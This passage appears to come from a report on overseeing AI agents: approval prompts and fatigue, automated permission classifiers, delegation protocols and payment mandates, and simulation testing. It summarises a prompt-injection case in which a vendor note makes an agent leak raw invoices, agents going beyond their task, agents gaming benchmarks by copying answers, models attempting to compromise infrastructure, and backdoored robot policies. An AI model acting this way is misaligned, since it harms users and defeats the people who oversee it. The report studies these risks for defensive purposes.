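| A final result | A full basket before checkout | Visible mistakes | Mistakes that left no visible trace |

Approving a final result counts as confirmation only if the result has not yet taken effect. For example, deciding whether to accept a plate that a robot has already filled is review.

People seem to engage more with plans than with requests to approve single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of those requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't show that reviewing plans catches dangerous actions more often.

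A person who approves a single call may not notice that it completes a forbidden sequence, as with the calendar and email calls in Doshi and colleagues' example. In another example, from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

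Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per design. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
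| The same facts, reorganized around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The adjusted difference between the last two designs was 7.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Most prompts in products are more like the designs at the top of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that they typically show a raw command on a single line.

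Approving a class of actions avoids repeated prompts but can let through more actions that exceed the assigned task. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of the seven, those who decided only the cases a model passed on to them blocked 54%, and those who set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%.

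The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the actions outside the task that they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Setting rules may have made them less wary, but the experiment can't establish that this was the cause. Yan also recruited some of this group later, so the assignment was not fully random. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome, since at least 84% of each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

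### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop examining requests because they get so many. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

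In a controlled test for Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative.

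Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files partly to weak user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust.

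### Automated approval

Claude Code now starts in "auto mode" by default, where an AI classifier decides most requests that a person used to approve. Some safe operations, such as reading files, skip the classifier. For the rest, a quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions before blocking or allowing them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

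The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 planted commands in the test. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that the classifier usually detected the danger in the cases it missed, but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

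Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checkers in three coding agents. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of actions outside the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's.

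The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or the tools' output. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed only 8–26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. With the rules stated, the agents repeated the tasks and proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating the scope at the start may therefore prevent more errors than checking each action later. But the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answers, and a real user would have to think of them in advance.

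A person who already knows whose files they meant has an advantage over a classifier here. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people would use that knowledge or click "approve" without checking.

### Magentic-UI and other user studies

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, asks for confirmation based on how reversible an action is. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. A button click might be irreversible, so an AI judge decides whether it needs approval.

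In an hour-long study, 12 people used the agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices. Several wanted to approve payments, but six thought approving additions to a shopping cart was unnecessary. The study was too small and short to measure fatigue.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to cover the same study, since the tasks and several quotations match, and it reports how accurate the work was. Ten of 12 completed aquarium calculations were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. A later study, also with 12 people, tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed errors were more confident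 than before.

People can also check actively without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate when an agent should pause during a long task. If step k succeeds with probability pₖ, the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is correct is

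pᵢ₊₁ × pᵢ₊₂ × … × pⱼ

If each step is 95% reliable, the chance that an agent completes ten steps without an error is 60%. One model for scheduling human checks compares the time each check takes with the expected time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, the resulting schedule cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the model assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. If a step is irreversible, the check has to come before it, even if that takes longer.

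### Illustration: one harmful action in 200 requests

This example is illustrative, and its rates come from different studies or are assumptions. An agent makes 200 requests in one session. Ten are irreversible, including the single harmful one, which is equally likely to appear anywhere in the session. A person catches a harmful action 17% of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that, as in Anthropic's test. If the person confirms everything, the chance of catching it is

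(50/200 × 17%) + (150/200 × 5%) = 8%

If the person confirms only irreversible actions, all ten prompts fall within the period when the person catches a harmful action 17% of the time. If the harness correctly identifies the harmful action as irreversible 90% of the time, the chance of catching it is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. Asking less often nearly doubles the chance of catching the action, but it still gets through about 85% of the time. The advantage disappears if the harness identifies the action as irreversible less than 47% of the time. If the harmful action were reversible, the person would not be asked to confirm it and would have to notice the damage in time to undo it.

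Better prompts could help much more. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study caught 76% of unsafe requests when the prompt explained the consequence. At that rate, confirming only irreversible actions would catch the harmful one 68% of the time and take about five and a half minutes. The 68% figure is probably optimistic, because half the requests in that study were unsafe, compared with only one in ten here.

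### Whether people can supervise at this volume

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to oversee agents while they work, because mistakes can be irreversible, testing can't anticipate every situation and reviewing the output misses errors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents working at superhuman speed and scale are difficult to oversee effectively, and that oversight can remove much of the benefit of using them. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

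The evidence against human confirmation is strong for routine requests. In Anthropic's test, requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, people caught only six.

But that test doesn't show how well a laboratory manager would judge two or three well-explained purchases a week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The laboratory has good reason to keep human confirmation for irreversible actions, as long as requests are rare and explain the consequences. It also needs spending caps and other limits that work even when the manager isn't paying attention.

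### Where an agent can wait for an answer

An agent buying something through an API or a browser can usually pause at the last step before payment and ask a manager to approve the purchase. If the price changes before the agent pays, it should ask again, because the manager approved the purchase at the old price.

When one agent delegates to another, the manager may approve the delegation without seeing the action that results. For example, the manager might approve "ask the purchasing agent to get buffer" but not see the order. The second agent's checker has a similar problem, because it treats the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions when the work comes back. The second check can only warn about actions that have already happened, so whichever agent is about to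 pay should ask for confirmation.

Actions in a simulator rarely need human confirmation, but the simulator can show a technician the planned movements and volumes before the technician approves the real run.

A person may not have time to confirm an action while a robot is moving. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer even the shortest prompts, and a robot arm can hit something much sooner than that. The technician therefore has to confirm the plate, liquid, volumes and movements before the robot starts. Once it is moving, automatic limits and a way to stop it have to provide the protection.

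## Delegated tasks: identity, acceptance and responsibility

Delegation means handing over a task and the authority to carry it out. A manager who approves an order for one bottle of buffer has decided on the product and price. If the laboratory's agent instead asks a purchasing agent to find and buy the buffer, the purchasing agent makes those decisions, and it may pass part of the job to someone else.

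An agent that calls a tool doesn't hand over decisions in this way. When it orders through a supplier's API, for example, it has already chosen the action, and the API either carries it out or returns an error. The two main agent protocols follow this distinction. MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026). An agent that delegates through A2A can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. However, a tool can also pass a request to another agent, so the laboratory should ask who will choose the actions, whichever protocol is used.

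### What the delegator cannot observe

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. The principal relies on an agent, which in economics can be any person or firm acting for someone else. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does and may have different interests.

In the buffer purchase, one successful order shows little about the purchasing agent's competence, because almost any agent can handle an easy order. The laboratory also can't see how much effort the agent made, since an agent that compared six suppliers may return the same receipt as one that took the first search result. An AI agent has no use for a commission, but the company running it may earn one from a particular supplier and may have told the agent to favour that supplier. The agent may also subcontract to someone unknown to the laboratory, whose competence, effort and incentives are hidden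 too.

### One purchase and two handovers

Suppose the purchasing agent belongs to another company and hires a human courier to collect the bottle from the supplier. The bottle costs $48, and the laboratory will pay at most $60 including delivery. Each handover needs its own terms:

| | Laboratory's agent to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to courier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An agent run by a named company, acting for the laboratory | A named courier, who knows that the client is an AI agent and which company runs it |
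| Written brief | One bottle with this catalogue number by Friday, no substitutes | Collect one sealed parcel of harmless buffer and take it to the laboratory's reception by Friday |
| Budget | $60 in total | A $12 fee, with no authority to buy anything |
| Subcontracting | One courier, for delivery only | None |
| Evidence to return | The supplier's order record and receipt | The receptionist's signature and the time |
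| Acceptance test | A technician checks the bottle against the order, and the account shows one charge | The receptionist checks the parcel number and looks for damage |
| Dispute route | A named person at the purchasing company | A person at the purchasing company, not its agent |

Each acceptance test covers only what the recipient controls. If the supplier packed the wrong buffer, the technician should reject the purchase, but the courier has done the job and should still get the $12.

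### Proving who an agent acts for

The supplier has its own questions before it accepts an order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authenticated delegation as letting third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

One proposal uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state the agent's limits and when they expire. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people sign in to one service with an account from another or allow an app to read their calendar. It would inherit some of their drawbacks. Users might have to authorize an agent separately at every service, and the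 company that verifies identities could track which services the agent uses.

*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) covers agents that delegate work. It proposes cryptographic records of which agent created which, and explicit authorization for agents from different organizations to interact. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted internet standard.

In A2A, an agent's provider describes the agent's skills and how to reach it in a file called an agent card. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a signature on the card lets a client confirm that the card came from the web domain it names. The signature doesn't show that the agent performs the listed skills well, because the provider is describing its own agent.

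### Why authority should shrink

Each recipient does a smaller part of the job and so needs less authority. If A₁ is the set of actions the laboratory allows the purchasing agent, and A₂ is the set the purchasing agent allows the courier, the rule is

A₁ ⊇ A₂

and the same applies to any later handover. However long the chain becomes, nobody in it can then do anything the laboratory did not allow at the start. The laboratory should therefore give the purchasing agent a new key with these limits, not lend it a broader one.

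Money needs an additional rule. If the purchasing agent gave two helpers $60 each, neither would exceed the original limit, but together they could spend $120. The amounts it hands out have to satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

where B is what remains of its own budget. The bank or supplier has to keep the running total, because each helper sees only its own spending.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to stop permissions from growing as agents pass them on. But it notes that a model may choose the permissions in the first place. The credential would let the purchasing agent give the courier a payment card with a $12 limit, even though the courier has nothing to buy.

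Organizations may also describe the same permission differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate its permissions in a structured form, which the user or the first agent approves and logs. In their example, an accounting agent replies that it has read-only access to two columns of one dataset. If a purchasing agent misread its spending limit and replied "up to $60 per bottle", the mistake would be visible before it spent anything. The supplier or bank still has to enforce the limit.

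### Payment mandates and signed records

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to purchases. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, according to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer. He says the alliance has also received Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed authorizations called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the manager will be away when the agent buys the buffer, the process works like this:

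1. The manager signs open mandates that set the limits, such as one bottle for at most $60, and name the agent's cryptographic key.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of its contents and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact basket. They include a hash, a short code calculated from the supplier's record that would change if anyone altered the basket.
4. The supplier checks the basket against the manager's limits, and the payment provider checks the payment. Both checks must run in ordinary software, not in a language model.
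5. The agent receives signed receipts for the basket and the payment.

If the manager is present, they can approve the final basket directly. The version 0.2 specification doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. The manager would therefore have to sign mandates that name the purchasing agent's key, even though the laboratory's own agent found that company.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the manager authorized and what the supplier agreed to sell. More generally, a valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the text is true, that the signer understood it, or that the signer was the key's owner. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) adds that an approval can be genuine but out of date, and that permission to act doesn't prove that the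 action happened or had an acceptable result.

Koch also proposes a rule for what a piece of evidence can establish. In simplified notation,

trusted(e) = claimed(e) ∩ allowed(source of e)

so a piece of evidence e counts only for claims that its source is in a position to support. Koch developed the rule for software and hardware engineering, but it also suits the courier. A signed delivery note might claim that the parcel arrived and that it contained the right buffer. The courier never opened the parcel, so the laboratory should accept only the first claim. Koch's strict version would reject the whole note for claiming too much.

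### Why "completed" is only a claim

A2A tracks each delegated task through a set of states. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine, including "unspecified" for an unknown state. The other eight are:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | The agent is processing the task |
| Input required | The agent needs more information, such as whether a substitute is acceptable |
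| Authorization required | The agent needs a login or permission before it can continue |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error |
| Canceled | Someone cancelled the task before it finished |
| Rejected | The agent has declined to do the task |

The agent doing the work sends these updates, so "completed" means only that the agent reports success. No state records that the delegator has checked and accepted the result. "Rejected" means that the agent declined the task, not that the laboratory refused the bottle.

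When a task is delegated through a chain of agents, one claim can look like several. The courier reports a delivery, the purchasing agent marks its task "completed", and the laboratory's agent tells the manager that the buffer has arrived. To the manager, two agents appear to have confirmed the delivery, but both may be relying on the courier's report. Zhu and Cai conclude that A2A and MCP make it easier for systems to work together but do not make delegation trustworthy.

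The laboratory can add its own "accepted" status, which only the technician can set, and release payment only after the technician sets it. It also needs a dispute process outside the original task. Ghumare explains that a completed A2A task accepts no further messages, so a complaint about the wrong bottle has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one. A2A clients should expect to receive some notifications twice, so an agent that paid whenever it received "completed" could pay twice for one bottle.

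### When agents hire people

RentAHuman, the marketplace where agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible there on 20 February. Of these, 99 (33%) came through programmatic channels, with 52 using API keys and 47 using MCP.

AI agents may have written fewer than 99 tasks, since a person can use an API key, or more, since the count excludes tasks posted by software controlling an ordinary browser. Some accounts showed signs of automation. One posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them.

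The researchers found six kinds of abuse across the programmatic channels and the website: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. The extent is unclear because the six categories contain 35 tasks, but the researchers counted 51 abusive tasks when they tested seven simple screening rules. Some classifications are also debatable, since tasks such as phoning a public library could be harmless. The rules caught all 51 tasks with one false alarm, but the researchers wrote them after labelling the same tasks, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

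Workers had little way of knowing who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every poster who used a programmatic channel. Its "completed" status was also unreliable, because clients could close tasks themselves. Of the 37 tasks marked completed, 35 had no record of anyone being hired.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some clients got work done during the application stage without paying for it. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. A single trial can't show how common this is, and the 35 tasks could have other explanations, such as clients closing tasks they no longer needed.

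The study also covers a new site at a single point in time, and 57% of the tasks date from its launch week, so it can't show how people use the marketplace now. But it supports giving the courier more protection than the site offered. The purchasing company should set the fee aside before the courier starts and identify itself as the client.

### Responsibility in agent teams

Someone who sees an emergency is less likely to help when other people are present, partly because each person may expect another to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for this in AI agents by comparing a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

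In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

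(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between catching more cases and spending less.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, where the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model performs on its own, or in a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

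To find the cause, another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents' average detection rate was 24 points higher than that of teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap on that task, though a statistical adjustment can't prove it. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

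The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. The project manager made one programmer, the lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed them to edit any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both a lead and a specification caught a share of cases 32 percentage points higher than ordinary teams did. The lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone added 15. On the news task, the combination brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent.

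Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The study tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

A safety lead with access to everything seems to conflict with the rule that authority should shrink. For the buffer purchase, the laboratory could separate the kinds of authority by letting one person or agent read every order and message in the chain and stop the purchase, but not spend money. The lead in the study could also repair other agents' work, so the results don't show whether the power to stop would be enough by itself.

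### Delegation between organizations

A laboratory can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but it can't make another company's agents obey that lead. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines this problem and divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents are certain to share.

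Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent, as when the laboratory runs both the ordering agent and the purchasing agent. Under federated governance, several organizations share an environment with agreed rules. For example, a purchasing platform could require all its members to keep certain records and accept the same dispute process. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority.

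Reid and colleagues argue that failures can arise between agents, beyond any single organization's controls. At each successive tier, more of the available controls depend on other parties. The laboratory can quickly redesign its own agent, but on a shared platform it has to persuade the other members to change the rules. If it has neither control nor an agreement, it can still limit what it hands over, for instance by paying only on delivery. The Australian report focuses on dealings between agents, so it offers less guidance on hiring the courier.

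### Who answers for the result

Suppose the purchasing agent ignores the brief and substitutes a flammable solvent. The courier takes it on a bus, where the law forbids it, and the parcel leaks and injures a passenger. Nobody had information about both the substitution and the bus journey. The laboratory's agent had only a task marked as in progress, the supplier had a valid order from a business customer, and the courier had a sealed parcel labelled as harmless buffer.

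The law of agency determines when one party is liable for what another does on its behalf. South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for an act it never authorized if the agent reasonably appeared to have permission. The laboratory might therefore have to pay the supplier for the solvent. The supplier's case would probably be weaker if it could have checked a signed document limiting the agent to one bottle of buffer.

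South and colleagues also describe a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. Since the case involved one company and its own software, it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility along a chain. In 2025, South and colleagues still considered it uncertain how agency law would adapt to AI agents.

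There are good reasons to hold the laboratory responsible. It chose to delegate, and it benefits from the purchase. If delegators never had to answer for the result, they could also avoid blame by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. But this laboratory wrote a clear brief that ruled out substitutes, and if it had to bear the whole cost, the purchasing company would have less reason to supervise its agent.

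A contract could make each party responsible for what it controls. The laboratory would be responsible for its brief and its choice of contractor, and the purchasing company for the substitution and for misinforming the courier. The supplier would be responsible for any missing hazard label, and the courier for ignoring obvious warnings, such as a smell of solvent. But a court might divide the blame differently, and the injured passenger never agreed to the contract. The passenger shouldn't have to work out who did what before making a claim. One named party, probably the purchasing company in this case, should therefore compensate outsiders first and then recover the money from whoever else was at fault. To recover it, that party needs the right to see everyone's records, which the contract has to grant before the work begins.

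## Success in simulated environments and its transfer

A laboratory can test an agent on the buffer task in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, before giving it a real purchasing account and robot. An agent that fills a thousand virtual plates correctly has shown some competence, but it may still fail on a real plate. Transfer is the extent to which a result from a test environment holds in the environment where the agent will be used.

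### Five kinds of test environment

| Kind | In the buffer task | What the evaluator can see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: a program that calculates a world from written rules | A virtual robot, plate and liquid | Every variable, including the exact volume in each well | Anything the rules omit, such as foam or a worn seal |
| Resettable copy of a service | A copy of the supplier's shop with invented accounts | The whole database before and after an order | Real stock, other customers and the warehouse |
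| Language model imitating tools or users | A model that replies as the supplier's API would | The text of every request and reply | A real record behind the replies, unless the tester keeps one |
| Learned world model: a model trained on recordings that generates what happens next | Generated video of a robot filling the plate | The generated images | Measured volumes, and any guarantee that the images obey physics |
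| Digital twin: a virtual model linked to a particular machine by data | A model of the laboratory's own robot, updated from its sensors | The machine's reported state and history | Anything the sensors don't measure, such as the wrong liquid in a bottle |

Many tests combine these. τ-bench, for example, pairs a resettable database with a language model that plays the customer. Language models can also play the tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes safety tests in which one model imitated every tool that another model called. This lets researchers watch an agent attempt a harmful action without risking damage to a real system. But the imitation may not be consistent. A model playing the supplier might confirm an order and later reply that no such order exists.

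Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn in *AI Sandboxes* that a digital twin's link to real equipment can also give attackers another way in.

### From success in a test to success in use

Suppose the agent fills every virtual plate correctly. The conclusion that it will also fill real plates correctly needs four premises:

1. The test environment models the causes that matter.
2. The tested conditions cover the conditions of use.
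3. The agent did not exploit the test environment.
4. The agent would behave the same way if it took the setting for real.

An agent can get perfect test results even when one of these premises is false.

The objection to the first premise is that no simulator includes every cause of failure. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulated gripper yields in an idealized way and the simulated clock keeps perfect time, so the tests can't reveal failures caused by how a real gripper yields or by variations in timing. Timing is easy to overlook because a correct movement can still cause a failure if the command arrives late.

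However, a simulator needs to model only the causes that the claim depends on. If it models the arm and work surface accurately but the liquid crudely, it can show that the arm won't hit the plate, but it can't support a claim about liquid volumes. Singh and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence about each channel, such as sensing, timing and contact force. They accept coarser models for low-stakes debugging than for deployment decisions.

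The second premise is doubtful because nobody can list all the conditions of use. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) compared ways of generating test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and checked 1,800 scenarios against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios generated from a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, and scenarios built around imaginary customers covered 33.1%, so both methods left more than half untested. The first method's advantage over simply asking a model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. AI models judged the coverage, and their judgments were not checked against human ones.

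The same paper describes a Vietnamese bank's trial of an agent that screened new customers. The agent missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test set of unaccented names could not have revealed the fault.

A simple calculation shows how much a coverage gap can matter. If the tests cover a share q of the situations that arise in use, the failure rate in use is

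F = q × f + (1 − q) × u

where f is the failure rate in covered situations and u is the unknown rate in the rest. Suppose the tests cover 95% of situations and the agent fails in 1% of those. Since u could be anything from 0 to 100%, the failure rate in use could be anything from 0.95% to 5.95%. Repeating the same tests gives a better estimate of f but reveals nothing about u.

An attacker may even choose the condition that simulated tests leave out. Singh and colleagues discuss BadVLA, a study of hidden backdoors in robot policies, the learned programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The compromised policies could perform normally in ordinary simulated tasks and go wrong only when a particular trigger appeared.

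The conditions of use also include the harness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often models try to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during a security exercise. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs in ChatGPT's production harness with its system prompt. A test of the bare model could therefore greatly overstate how often the product would make such attempts.

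### Measuring transfer

The most direct way to measure transfer is to run matched trials in both settings. In this invented example, the laboratory fills 100 plates on its robot and simulates each one from the same starting conditions:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicts success | 88 | 8 |
| Simulator predicts failure | 3 | 1 |

The overall success rates are fairly close, at 96% in the simulator and 91% on the robot. But the simulator predicted only one of the nine real failures, so it would be nearly useless for deciding which plates need checking. The laboratory can see this mismatch only because it paired each simulated trial with a real one.

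SIMPLER, introduced in 2024, applies paired testing to robots that handle objects. According to Singh and colleagues, it compares policies on matched real and simulated tasks, examining whether the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real trials and how sensitive the results are to changes in test conditions. A developer can use such a simulator to choose between two versions of a policy without running hundreds of real trials for each. The evidence applies only to the range of tasks studied and doesn't cover contact with people or deliberate attacks.

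A correct ranking also doesn't establish how often a robot will fail. Suppose three versions of the dispensing software have these failure rates:

| Version | In the simulator | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 3% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 50% |

The ranking and the correlation are both perfect, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope. Version A is therefore the right choice for a developer, but a laboratory that expects it to ruin one plate in a hundred will lose ten. The laboratory could use the real trials to correct the simulated rates, but the tenfold relationship might not hold for version D, especially if the developers had tuned that version in the simulator.

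A third approach is to alter the simulated dynamics, such as the friction, the delay between commands or the thickness of the liquid. If the agent's success rate drops from 99% to 60% when the liquid is slightly thicker, the laboratory needs to measure how thick its own buffer is before relying on the 99%. If the rate barely changes, the laboratory can worry less about that property. Engineers call such random variation domain randomization. Altering the dynamics tests only the properties that the simulator represents, so a simulator that doesn't model foam can't show how the agent would handle it.

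Engineers can also adjust a simulator until it reproduces measurements from the real machine. They then need new measurements to test it, because its agreement with the original ones is partly a result of the adjustment.

Learned video models can also serve as test environments for robots, but they need the same comparisons with the real world. Singh and colleagues cite Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video of possible robot actions. Its developers reported physical inaccuracies in scenes with a lot of contact between objects. A generated video could therefore show a convincing pipette but have the liquid appear from nowhere, and judges who watched it might approve a movement that would leave a real well empty.

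Contact matters for most manipulation tasks, so good results on scenes where the robot only reaches towards an object wouldn't justify trust in scenes where it grips one. A learned model also adds a security problem, because someone who tampers with its weights can change the test results without touching the robot's policy. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend tracing where the weights came from and checking the physics independently.

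### Scores earned through shortcuts

The third premise fails when an agent succeeds through something the test made available by accident. For example, if the agent in the simulated buffer task can read the stored volume of each well, a variable the real robot does not have, it can top up any wells that are short and get a perfect score.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports an audit of 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. An AI judge looked for evidence that the test had exposed a shortcut, that the agent had used it, and that the score overstated the ability the test was meant to measure. The audit also counted grading faults, even if the agent had not exploited them.

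The audit found such problems in 67.0% of the runs from Frontier Science, where agents were supposed to solve research problems themselves but often found the source paper and copied from it. The figure for AutoLab was 66.7% (24 of 36 runs). It was 21.7% or less in every other set of runs, and zero in five of them.

These percentages don't show how common shortcuts are in general. The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. Of all 960 attempts, about 34% passed with a misleading score. For five of the benchmarks, the researchers audited runs they had already flagged as suspicious. Four of the five sets with no problems came from the team's internal tests.

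On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the judge missed 9 of the 38 in which the agent had copied the source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 15. The true number of copied solutions may therefore be higher than the judge's count.

To measure the effect on scores, Shao and colleagues calculate

G = S_exploit − S_intended

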